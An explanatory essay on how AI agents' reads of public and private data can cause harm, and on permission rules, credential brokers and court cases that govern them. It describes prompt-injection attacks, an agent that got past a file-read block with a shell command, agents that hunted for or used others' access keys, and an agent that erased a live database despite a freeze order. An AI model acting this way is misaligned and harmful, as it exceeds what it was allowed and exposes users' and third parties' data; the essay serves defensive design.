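# Public and private data reads by AI agents, and when a person should review them

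## What an agent's read is and how it can do harm

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a file reader or a database query. A read is a tool call made to obtain information. A public read obtains information that its holder offers to anyone, such as a published timetable. A private read obtains information that its holder lets only certain people see, such as a mailbox, a payroll table or a colleague's notes, even if no access control enforces that limit. Whoever runs an agent has to decide which reads to allow, which to refuse and which to hold until a person has reviewed them.

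### One step of an agent's work

Suppose a manager asks an agent whether the firm has paid a certain supplier. The model cannot open the accounts itself, so it must request data from the program that surrounds it. *How tool use works*, a developers' guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the process. The program sends the model the manager's question and a list of tools. The model responds with a structured request that gives a tool's name and arguments, in this case a database query for that supplier's invoices. The program runs the query and sends the resulting rows to the model. The model may then request another call, such as a search of the bank statements, and the cycle repeats until it produces a final answer.

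A permission rule acts between the model's request and its execution. TYPO3's *Tool/function calling*, a guide for developers on that web publishing system, places a gate there, written in ordinary code, that admits or denies each call before the application executes it. Anthropic points out in the documentation for Claude Code, its agent for programming work, that the surrounding program enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt affect only what the model attempts. An operator's rule blocking the payroll folder therefore holds even if the model disregards an instruction not to open it.

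Operators cannot add this kind of gate to some tools. When a customer enables Anthropic's web search and page retrieval tools, Anthropic runs them on its own servers, and the search is usually over before the customer's program receives anything. To check each such read beforehand, an operator needs a search tool that runs in the operator's own program.

A model's context is everything it has available when it produces its next piece of text: the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context more exactly, as the set of tokens (the fragments of words a model processes) used to generate a response. Once the program passes the query's result to the model, the context contains the supplier's invoices and anything else in those rows, such as the supplier's bank details, whether or not the task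 required it.

### Credentials, scope, prompt injection and exfiltration

A credential is anything that shows a system that the caller is allowed access, such as a password, a key, a token, or a logged-in browser session. The accounts database accepts the agent's query because the program attaches a key to it.

The scope of a credential is the set of data and operations it opens, which is often wider than the task requires. A key to the accounts database may open the payroll table along with the invoices. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes a July 2025 case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The database was later restored. The user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent held one credential that reached both the development system and the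 live one. That credential would also have let the agent read the live records.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, to divert the agent from its user's task. NIST, the US standards institute, also calls this agent hijacking. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives a minimal example in which a user asks for a summary of a web page, and a sentence on the page claims that the user wants private data emailed to a stranger. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the attack can work because the model receives the user's instructions and the page's text as one sequence of tokens, and models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

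Real attacks are wordier and more polite. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looks like a follow-up on a company restructuring, but partway down it says the recipient's assistant is fully authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the email worked half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to do deep research on that day's emails.

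How often such attacks succeed varies a good deal with the model and the program around it. In a three-week public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 (about 3 per cent) succeeded. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, all 720 attempts failed against three recent Claude models in Claude Code, where an automated reviewer checked the models' actions. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, would like more independent confirmation before he accepts that Anthropic has solved the problem for its users.

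Exfiltration is the movement of private data to someone who should not have it, and a read can cause it without any email or upload. An agent that fetches a web page sends the page's address to the server that hosts it. If an attacker has induced the agent to add a customer list to the end of the address, the attacker can find the list in the server's records. Opening a file can also send data out. On Windows, looking up a file on a network share can send the user's credentials to whatever machine the path names, so Anthropic normally has Claude Code ask the user about such reads even when a rule already allows file reading.

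### Why permission systems have treated reading as safe

The habit of treating reads as safe is older than AI agents. Under RFC 7231, a web standard quoted by the software consultancy thoughtbot, a type of request is "safe" if it is essentially read-only and reasonable use of it is not expected to cause harm or loss of property. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference for web developers, explains that browsers rely on this when they load pages in advance. Harm here means harm to the server and what it stores. The definition does not cover whether the person asking should have the information, which web developers control through logins.

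Agent builders adopted the same division. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only, and the standard's maintainers say this mark is typically used to skip the confirmation dialog. The sales software vendor Outreach describes its read-only tools as "safe to auto-approve" and reports that most client programs approve them without asking. Docker's sample configuration for its agent software allows every tool whose name begins with "read". Claude Code opens files without approval but requires approval for shell commands and edits, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*.

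The exemption makes sense because a read leaves nothing to repair, and a programmer who assigns an agent to a code repository has in effect already agreed that it will open the files there. An agent that stopped for approval at each file would be of little use. But this reasoning holds only if someone has already set limits on what the agent can read. UT Austin's slides put reading in the tier of actions that need no approval, on the condition that the agent's credentials have a limited scope.

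Outside such a boundary, the read-only mark conveys very little. The Model Context Protocol has four hints about a tool's behaviour, which cover whether it changes anything, whether the change is destructive, whether repeating the call is harmless and whether the tool reaches outside systems. None records whether the data is private. In March 2026, GitHub and OpenAI staff had a draft proposal for sensitivity marks. The protocol's maintainers write that the risk of an email search tool depends on which other tools the agent has in the session. Reads are usually let through because they are reversible. An administrator can restore a deleted table from a backup but cannot make a recipient forget what was in it, so reversibility is a weaker reason when the concern is disclosure.

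### Three ways in which a read does harm

If an agent has no right to the information it reads, the harm is complete when the result comes back, even if the information goes no further. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. An agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. The search changed nothing on the machine and involved no attacker, but it was still improper because whoever issued those tokens may have meant them for different work. The person wronged may also be someone other than the user. A manager may be entitled to ask about a supplier but not to see colleagues' salaries, and the manager's consent to the read does not replace the colleagues' consent.

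A private read also leaves a copy in the context, and possibly in the logs of the company that provides the model. In the loop that Anthropic describes, the model retains nothing between requests, so the program resends the whole conversation each time, including earlier results. If an agent opens a medical record on the third step of a twenty-step task, the record goes to the provider with each of the seventeen requests that follow, unless the program removes it. If the provider logs requests, the record stays in those logs for as long as the provider keeps them. An operator who runs the model on its own machines avoids the outside copy, but its own logs may also keep the record.

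Information an agent has read can remain available to it after the raw result is removed from its context. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code has the model write a summary and continues from that, and many agents keep notes in files that they reload in later sessions. Anthropic recommends both techniques for long tasks. They are useful because they preserve details, but those details can include a person's diagnosis, stored in a notes file that nobody thinks of as a medical record.

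The remaining harm comes when a later step passes the data on. Prompt injection can cause this. Willison cites an attack on GitHub's official tool server, in which an agent could read a public issue filed by an attacker, open the user's private repositories and publish their contents in a pull request. The attack began with a public read, so a rule that blocked only private reads would have allowed that first read. The attack was dangerous because it combined private data, untrusted content and a way to send the data out. An agent can also leak data without an attacker. In another incident in Anthropic's account, an agent set out to share a script for debugging and wrote a command to post it on GitHub's public snippet service, although the user might well have considered the script confidential.

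These harms need controls at different points. Only a check before the read can prevent improper access, but a leak can still be stopped afterwards. OpenAI does this in ChatGPT by detecting when something learned in the conversation is about to go to a third party, then either asking the user to confirm or blocking the transmission. A system with good controls on outgoing data can let more reads through, but those controls don't stop the manager from seeing a colleague's salary.

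### Four outcomes and two errors

When the model proposes a read, the program can allow it, allow it with limits, refuse it, or escalate it, which means holding it until a person approves or refuses it. In the supplier case, the program would allow a query on the invoices table. If the agent requested the entire table, the program might return only one supplier's rows, without the bank details. It would refuse a query on payroll. It could escalate a request for the finance director's correspondence with the supplier, which might settle the question but might also contain much else.

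Most products have allow, ask and deny lists for three of these outcomes and set limits by other means, such as a sandbox that confines what a command can reach. The order in which the program checks the lists can determine whether a read triggers a prompt. Suppose an operator allows all file reads but adds a rule to ask about a folder of contracts. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a read from the folder produces a prompt. Docker's software checks deny, then allow, then ask, so the same read goes ahead without a prompt.

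A refusal may cover less than its author intended. Anthropic warns that a rule against reading a certain file stops Claude Code's own file tools and the common shell commands it recognises, but does not stop a script that opens the file itself. In a November 2025 demonstration that Willison reports, the file-reading tools of Google's coding agent Antigravity blocked it from opening a file of keys, and the agent then used a shell command to display the contents. Escalation works only if someone is available to respond, and on an unattended run there may be nobody. UT Austin's slides advise that an operator's absence should never count as permission.

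An escalation rule can fail by asking a person to review a read unnecessarily, or by not asking when review is needed. In a hypothetical week, an agent makes 1,000 reads, of which 10 are improper, meaning that an informed and attentive reviewer would refuse them. A rule that holds 9 of those 10 for review, along with 5 per cent of the proper reads, sends a person about 59 requests. About 50 of these are unnecessary, and one improper read still goes through unreviewed. Tightening the rule to catch that read will usually add to the unnecessary requests. Anthropic describes the same trade-off in its automated reviewer, and also observes that people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Unnecessary requests can therefore lead people to approve improper reads.

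### Two questions that are easy to merge

Whether information is public or private depends on who its holder intends to have access, not on whether an agent used a credential to read it. An agent can therefore read private information without logging in, or public information after logging in.

An agent that compares hotels in a browser where its user is logged in to several accounts makes credentialed reads of public pages. The logins don't help the search, and a malicious page could exploit them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* therefore advises people who use the Atlas browser for holiday research to choose logged-out mode if the task does not require signing in. By contrast, an agent needs no credential to open a .env file, a plain text file in which programmers commonly keep passwords and keys for the software they are writing, even though it is among the most private files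 on a programmer's machine. A rule that sent only credentialed reads to a person for review would interrupt the hotel search but let the agent read the keys.

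## Telling a public read from a private one

The program that runs an agent can rarely ask the holder of a page or file who may see it, so it has to infer this before the read. It can apply five tests: whether the read needs a credential, whether the holder marks the information as open, whether a stranger could find it without the user's help, whether it concerns identifiable people or secrets, and whether the intended use fits the setting in which someone gave it. These run roughly from easiest to hardest to apply. The program attaches the credential itself, so it can detect when a read will use one. Judging the setting requires information about the task, the people concerned and what they expect.

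### Credentials

A credential requirement is reasonable evidence that information is private, because holders usually require a login to keep some people out. But some holders require a key only to count requests or slow down heavy users, and give one to anyone who registers. A statistics office may do this with figures it wants everyone to have.

The opposite error, mistaking a private read for a public one because it needs no credential, often comes from where the agent runs. Many firms let any machine on the office network open the staff directory or the internal handbook without logging in. An agent on that network sends the same plain request it would send to a public website and receives the handbook. The request contains no key because being on the network is enough to get access. An operator can correct for this by listing the firm's internal addresses and treating everything there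 as private.

### The holder's own markings

An access list names the people or groups who may open a file. On code-hosting sites such as GitHub, owners set each repository to public or private. A licence states the terms on which others may copy or reuse a work. A program can often look these up before it opens anything. If the holder chose them deliberately, they are better evidence of whether data is public or private than a login is.

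Often nobody decided to give people access to the data. A shared drive may open each new folder to the whole firm by default, and an employee who saves a salary table there may never have looked at the setting. The person who makes a repository public may also have no right to publish what is in it, for example when a programmer uploads a customer list along with the code.

An agent can also misjudge whether a source is public by relying on its licence, which governs reuse, not access. Anyone may read a newspaper's front page even though it comes with no permission to copy it, so a missing licence is no evidence that a page is private. A software library with an open licence may sit in a private repository, so the licence is only weak evidence that the agent's copy is public.

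A read is still private when the user is on the file's access list, because the list shows that the holder limits who can see the file. The read is probably proper, since this user is allowed access. But if a program records only "access allowed", its record doesn't distinguish this read from a public one, and that difference becomes important once the contents go into a report for other people.

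### Whether a stranger could find it

Online document services let users open a document to anyone with the link. The document needs no login and its setting contains the word "anyone", so a program that looked only at credentials and markings would class it as public. But a supplier who shares a quotation this way usually means it for the people who receive the link. The address is long and random, so it works like a password, and recipients can forward it.

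One test of whether a read is public is whether someone with no connection to the user could reach the document through a search engine or a link on a public page. OpenAI applies a version of this test by looking up an address in an index of public web pages before an agent opens it.

The check raises false alarms on new and obscure pages. For example, a town council may publish a tender notice hours before any search engine lists it. The check also misses leaks, because a stolen customer database on a public forum or a password that a programmer left in a public repository is easy to find.

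The test should count a file as public only if someone has published its address, not if an agent could merely guess it. Companies keep files in online storage areas called buckets, whose addresses often include the company's name. An agent might try a supplier's name followed by "-invoices" and get the files if the owner has left the bucket open. A stranger could have made the same guess, so a test based only on whether the files can be found without the user would count them as public. When checking whether a link is public, an operator must also avoid pasting it into an outside search engine, because that discloses the link if it is private.

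### What the content concerns

A diagnosis, a salary or a password can do harm wherever it is stored, so an operator might prefer to judge a read by its content. But the program has to classify the read before anyone has seen the content. It can use the file's name, its folder or the column headings of a database table. Or a separate scanner can open the file first and report only what kind of data it contains. This keeps the data out of the model's context, although the scanner has still read it.

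Names are a poor guide to privacy because public information is full of them. Press releases quote executives, and company registers list directors. A rule that held every read containing a person's name for review would interrupt much of an agent's ordinary web research. But a spreadsheet called "Q3 model" may reveal a planned takeover without naming anyone, and a crime table for a small village may identify the only household that reported a burglary. Content is more useful for ranking private reads by potential harm than for deciding which reads are private.

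### The setting in which someone gave the information

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies information technology, proposed the theory of contextual integrity in 2004 and developed it in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). On her account, people share information within settings such as medicine, employment or friendship, and each setting has norms about who may pass what to whom. A flow of information respects privacy when it follows those norms. Five parameters describe a flow:

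- the subject, whom the information concerns
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition on which the information passes, such as confidence, consent or legal duty

For example, a purchasing manager asks an assistant to compare suppliers of cardboard boxes, and the assistant proposes to open the current contract with one of them. The supplier is both the subject and the sender of the information, and the manager receives it through the assistant. The supplier gave its prices and delivery terms on the understanding that the firm would use them to manage its purchases and keep them confidential. Opening the contract to compare suppliers fits that understanding. If the manager then tells the assistant to quote those prices to a rival supplier, the rival becomes a new recipient and the firm breaks confidentiality, although the assistant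 has read nothing new. If the firm rents its model from an outside provider, the provider is also a recipient, which the contract may or may not allow.

Credentials, markings, findability and content are evidence of whether information is public or private. Contextual integrity is a separate test of whether a particular flow of information is proper. The assistant's read of the contract is private and proper. If the assistant instead pieced together a saleswoman's home address, family and holidays from open web pages, every read would be public, but most people would still object. Nissenbaum developed the theory partly in response to cases like this, where someone defends a use of information by saying it was already public.

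A US federal appeals court considered a similar objection in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (Ninth Circuit, 2022). The data-analysis company hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their staff, including predictions of who might leave. The court accepted that LinkedIn's privacy argument had some merit. As the trial judge had observed, members who make their profiles public do not necessarily want third parties to collect them for every purpose. More than 50 million members had also switched off notices about changes to their profiles, which LinkedIn took as a sign that many did not want employers to learn of a job search.

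The appeals judges still gave the argument little weight. LinkedIn's privacy policy warned members that others could see what they posted. Members might have switched off the notices just to avoid annoying their contacts, and LinkedIn itself sold recruiters alerts about profile changes.

As the disagreement suggests, the main weakness of contextual integrity as a working test is that someone has to decide what the norms are. An operator can write some of them down, such as a rule that contract prices stay within the purchasing department, but there is little custom yet about what an agent may read on a person's behalf. The program also needs a trustworthy statement of the read's purpose. It should take the purpose from the user's request, not the agent's explanation, because a prompt injection may cause the agent to give a false reason.

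### Eight reads for one supplier comparison

The assistant proposes eight reads to complete the comparison of box suppliers. The last column classifies each read by the holder's intention, as far as the tests reveal it.

| Proposed read | Needs a credential? | Does the holder mark it as open? | Could a stranger find it? | People or secrets? | Does the use fit the setting? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
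| Supplier's public price page | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Public |
| The same page, logged in | Yes | Yes, for list prices | Yes, for list prices | Only if it shows the firm's own discount | Yes | Public, apart from any discount |
| Quotation open to "anyone with the link" | No | Only to people who have the link | No | Probably, in the prices | Yes, if the supplier sent it for this purchase | Private |
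| Company's contract folder | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, for these suppliers' contracts | Private |
| Colleague's mailbox | Yes | No | No | Yes | No, unless the colleague agrees | Private |
| Settings file holding passwords | No | No | No | Yes | No | Private |
| Open storage bucket at a guessed address | No | The setting is open, perhaps by mistake | No | Unknown before the read | Unknown | Private unless the owner confirms otherwise |
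| Public statistics service with a free key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes, with the firm's own key | Public |

The logged-in price page is hard to classify because it may contain confidential terms. Suppliers often show customers their negotiated discounts after they log in. If list prices are enough for the comparison, the assistant can avoid the problem by fetching the page without logging in.

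The table lists the bucket as private because wrongly reading the files is worse than wrongly skipping them. If the owner exposed them by mistake, an assistant that opens them has read another company's papers and cannot undo it. An assistant that skips files the owner meant to publish loses a source, but the owner can easily confirm that they are public.

A program that used credentials alone would class only three of the eight correctly: the public price page, the contract folder and the mailbox. One that accepted the holder's settings without question would get six right and misclassify the link-shared quotation and the bucket. Findability, with the exclusion for guessed addresses, classes all eight correctly, counting the logged-in page as public. However, these examples are hand-picked, and none is a leak, which is where findability does worst.

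How the program should handle a read depends on the task as well as on whether the data is public or private. The contract folder and the colleague's mailbox are both private, but the manager's task gives the program a good reason to open the folder and none to open the mailbox.

### Public data and other people's keys

An agent can also read public data improperly. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had searched the open web for exposed API keys, the passcodes that let software use an online service. The agents then used those keys to pull figures from the FBI's public crime-statistics site. Someone had left one of the keys on an obscure code-sharing page on GitHub.

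The researchers said that the agents had bypassed restrictions on bots, not hacked a private FBI database, and that almost anyone could have obtained a key. The figures were public even though they required a key, because the site exists to publish them, and the GitHub page was open to anyone. A program that checked only whether each read was public or private could have allowed both reads.

The agents acted improperly when they used other people's keys. A service that issues a key to each user can tell whose requests it is answering and can limit them. By borrowing keys, the agents made requests in other people's names. Contextual integrity fits this case well, because the service gave each key to one person for that person's own use, and that condition still applied after the key was carelessly uploaded. A simpler check would also have worked, since an operator knows which keys it has issued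 to its agents and can refuse requests that carry any other.

DeGraff linked the same activity to Vanderbilt University, whose public statistics page showed agents requesting a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. The agents wrote their FBI queries and one user's borrowed key into a log that anyone could see, exposing the key further.

It is less certain who built the agents than what they did. Outside investigators reconstructed the activity from traces on websites, and Nolan describes the agents only as "seemingly" OpenAI's. OpenAI did not immediately answer her request for comment. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, the company told Reuters that its review had so far found nothing else as severe or extensive as its agents' earlier break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In that reply,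 OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the FBI queries.

### What the law adds

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Courts have had to decide what counts as authorisation, and their decisions only partly match the distinction between public and private reads.

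In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a Georgia police sergeant did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when he used his valid login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress, a person who may obtain information on a computer does not break this law by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. The law firm Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court’s Van Buren Decision* quotes the Court's description of the question as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or a given area within it. The Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too.

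This approach gives little weight to the purpose of a read, which is central to contextual integrity. If a manager is allowed to open a shared mailbox, an assistant that uses the manager's login to search it for gossip may comply with the Act but break the firm's rules. An operator therefore cannot assume that a read is proper because it isn't a hacking offence.

The Ninth Circuit applied the gates question to public web pages in the hiQ case, after LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop collecting profiles. The court said that a computer hosting a public website "has erected no gates to lift or lower", according to National Law Review's *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. The court also concluded from the Act's history that Congress meant to protect information "delineated as private through use of a permission requirement of some sort", as reported in *Once Again, LinkedIn Can’t Use CFAA To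 Stop Unwanted Scraping* (2022) on Eric Goldman's blog.

That category is narrower than the private reads in the table. The open bucket doesn't require permission, so on the court's reasoning an agent that copied its contents might not break the Act, although the court was not deciding such a case. The ruling was also provisional. The court upheld a temporary order in hiQ's favour because hiQ had raised "serious questions". Later in 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment against it. A company can therefore be liable for breach of contract even if it has not broken the Act.

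### When the user agrees and the site objects

An agent often works inside an account that its user is entitled to open, on a site whose owner does not want agents there, as in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and buy them. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to evade technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising.

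On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon while the case continued. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which she read to mean that the customers' permission was not enough. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that a company could not keep using Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account holders had agreed.

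The appeals court cancelled her order on 4 August 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says the result depended on the route the data took. The assistant captures screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not.

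The court found that Perplexity was probably the wrong defendant under the Act, so it did not need to decide whether a user's permission outweighs a site's objection. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy, who had criticised Chesney's order, welcomed the decision. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), he quotes the panel's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position, said the result was right on both the law and the technology.

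The ruling leaves users in a weaker position than Perplexity. In comments below McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. The judges wrote in a footnote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service. Goldman sees a problem either way. If websites can strictly enforce such terms, people may be liable under terms they have never read, but if they can't, a site that has clearly refused agents has little way to make that refusal effective.

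How an agent operates could also change the outcome. Cooley points out that the judges left room for liability where an agent has more autonomy or where the AI company's servers communicate directly with the website. Many agents run in a browser on the AI company's own machines, so these companies cannot assume that the August ruling protects them.

The case was still going on in December 2026, and no court had given a final answer on whether the customer's permission is enough. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal (FindLaw, 2026), but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December, the trial judge dismissed part of the new complaint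 but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

Amazon also uses technical measures to keep agents out. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta, in September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could not see passwords or payment methods.

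A rule that covers only who may see a page misses this kind of objection. Amazon lets customers read their own order history but forbids their agents from fetching it. An operator needs to record separately whether a site allows agents, because neither a valid login nor the customer's consent shows this.

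## Giving an agent credentials only for the reads its task needs

An operator can classify many of an agent's reads as public or private before it starts work by giving it two channels for reading. The open channel carries no credentials, so it normally returns only what a site shows to an anonymous visitor. The credentialed channel reaches private data, but only through a program that holds the keys and checks each request. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues for first reducing what an agent can do, so that fewer of its actions need judging.

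### An open channel without credentials

The simplest channel for public reads is a browser with an empty profile, which has no saved logins, cookies or passwords. In it, the purchasing assistant can see a supplier's list prices but not the firm's own discount. A malicious page can still mislead the model, but it can't use the manager's accounts through that browser.

An agent can search a cached index instead of the live web. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI collects the pages in advance and Codex receives the stored results, so the sites receive no request, and an attacker can't collect private data that the agent has added to a page's address. OpenAI adds that the index reduces exposure to planted instructions, although users should still treat the results as untrusted. Stored pages also go out of date, so an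 assistant that compares this week's prices may need the live, logged-out browser.

An anonymous request can still return private data if the agent runs on the office network. Codex has an optional network proxy that filters outgoing traffic and, by default, blocks addresses on private networks. The proxy also checks where a web address leads, so it blocks a public-looking name that points to a machine inside the office, even if the operator has allowed that name. OpenAI calls this check best-effort. If network access is on and the proxy is off, commands that Codex runs can reach any destination.

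The block on private addresses can also interfere with ordinary work. The configuration that OpenAI's own staff use lifts the block so that Codex can reach programs on the same machine (OpenAI, 2026). The documentation describes a narrower option, an exception for one named local address.

The open channel also requires a machine with no stored passwords, because an agent without credentials of its own can use one it finds in a file. In the hosted version of Codex, secrets are available only while a setup stage installs the software the task needs. OpenAI removes them before the agent starts.

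### A credentialed channel run by a broker

A credential broker is a program, separate from the model, that stores keys and issues temporary ones when a task needs them. Suppose the purchasing assistant needs the firm's current contract with a box supplier:

1. When the manager starts the task, the program loads a template that the firm has approved for supplier comparisons. The template allows reads of certain suppliers' contracts and nothing else.
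2. The program compares the template with the manager's own permissions and keeps only what both allow.
3. The model requests a contract by name. The request contains no key.
4. The program checks the request against the limits from step 2 and asks the broker for a token.
5. The broker issues a token that can read from the contract store for a few minutes.
6. The program attaches the token, sends the request and passes the contract's text to the model.

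Silverlock describes a design of this kind, as does Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026). Auth0 and Cloudflare both sell products for this work, so their claims about its benefits deserve some caution. But the design does keep the model from revealing the key if an attacker plants an instruction to do so, because the model never has the key. Auth0 acknowledges that many real systems lack this protection because developers pass keys into the tools' code or settings.

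A broker can still allow improper reads. An attacker who has hijacked the assistant can request any contract the template allows, and the broker will supply a valid token for it.

Tokens can also leak, for example through logs. The DPoP standard ties each token to a separate key that stays with the program, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. According to Silverlock, the proof sent with each request covers its type and web address but not its search terms or other arguments. The program therefore has to check the complete request and send it unchanged. Otherwise, a request for one supplier's contracts could be changed after the check to ask for all contracts.

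### Limiting a token by task, source and time

Silverlock gives the example of a grant that lets one agent read three named tables for the next ten minutes, for one task. Auth0 recommends defining permissions by the job. A support agent, for example, would get the customer contacts for its assigned tickets, not the whole customer database.

The limit on source stops a token for one system from working at another. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a program to name the server it wants a token for, and requires each server to reject tokens issued for any other. A payroll server must therefore reject a token issued for the contract server. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also allows a server to list only the tools that a token gives access to. If one server offers both contracts and payroll, it can withhold the payroll tool's description from an assistant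 with access only to contracts.

A time limit reduces the value of a leaked token. If a token expires after ten minutes, someone who finds it in last week's logs can't use it.

An agent's credentials can only be as narrow as the scopes the data holder offers. Auth0 describes a support agent that needs to give small refunds but receives control over all billing, because the service offers no narrower scope. The same problem arises with reads if a document store's only read permission covers every document. The broker can't divide that scope, so the program has to check which document each request is for. Silverlock points out that the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules don't define limits on individual tools or arguments, which leaves those limits to whoever builds the program or the server.

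### Requesting more scope during a task

Templates can't cover every read a task might need. For example, the box contract may refer to a price schedule in a folder that the assistant can't open. With incremental authorisation, an agent starts with a narrow scope and requests more when a server refuses a read. OAuth, the standard many apps use to let people give one app access to their account with another, supports this approach, and the Model Context Protocol builds on OAuth.

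The program first sends a request without a token. The contract server refuses it and should list the scope required, such as permission to read files. The program then requests that scope from an authorisation server, which can ask the manager for consent before issuing a token. If a later read needs more, the contract server refuses again and lists what is missing, and the program repeats the process. The manager therefore gets a specific question when the assistant needs the price schedule, instead of a long list of permissions at the start. Under the Model Context Protocol, programs should retry only a few times before treating a refusal as final.

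This procedure adds scope but never removes any. When the program requests a new scope, it also requests the earlier ones again to keep permissions it still needs. By the end of a long session, the token may give access to everything the assistant has needed. Under Silverlock's stricter rule, a running task can never exceed the limit set at its start, and wider access requires a new task. An operator can combine the two by using the template as that limit and letting the assistant begin with less. The program could then ask the manager about the price schedule if the template covers that folder, and would otherwise refuse the read.

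Ending the grant when the task ends matters because it keeps the agent from relying on old consent. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, points out that OAuth records consent once, but the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the person never imagined.

Software support for incremental requests has been patchy. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reports that adding a scope required logging out completely and consenting again. The software vendor WunderGraph tried the procedure with the protocol's official example program and concluded in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* that the problem was still unsolved, contrary to its expectations. When adding a scope is this awkward, developers have a strong reason to request every scope at the start.

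### Where to enforce the limits

A limit written only in the prompt does not bind the model because, as Silverlock points out, the model can be talked past it. An operator can instead enforce limits in four places outside the model, using ordinary code that the model can't override. The checks in each place miss different problems.

| Place | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool wrapper, the code that runs a tool call | The tool and its arguments, such as the supplier's name | Scripts that reach the data without the tool |
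| Operating-system sandbox | The files and connections that any process uses, including scripts the agent writes | Differences between records inside a permitted file |
| Network proxy | The destination of each connection | Local files and, usually, the contents of encrypted requests |
| Data holder's own server | The account, the token's scope and the record requested | Improper reads within a scope that is too broad |

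For data on another system, the server that holds the data is the most dependable of these, because it still applies its rules if an attacker takes over the program that runs the agent. It can't protect files on the agent's own machine, which need a sandbox. OpenAI says that on a user's machine, Codex by default has no network access and can write only in the working folder. Neither default stops the agent from opening a password file, so an operator who wants to prevent that must also restrict reading.

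When several places limit what an agent can read, one can make up for a mistake in another. OpenAI's staff configuration lets Codex run, without approval, a command that inspects Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. The rule matches only the start of the command, so it also matches a request for passwords stored in Kubernetes. Unless another rule blocks that request, whether Codex can read the passwords depends on what the server allows the employee's account to read.

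A model can still persuade a person to loosen these controls. OpenAI limits this risk by having administrators set some requirements that employees can't override.

### What the Model Context Protocol's hints can and cannot show

The protocol's hints about its tools, formally called annotations, do not enforce any limits. One hint marks a tool as read-only. Another, the open-world hint, indicates whether a tool deals with outside parties, as a web search does, or with a closed set of data. Queries to payroll, mailboxes, medical records and contract folders can all be read-only and closed-world, though an operator might mistake that combination for the safest.

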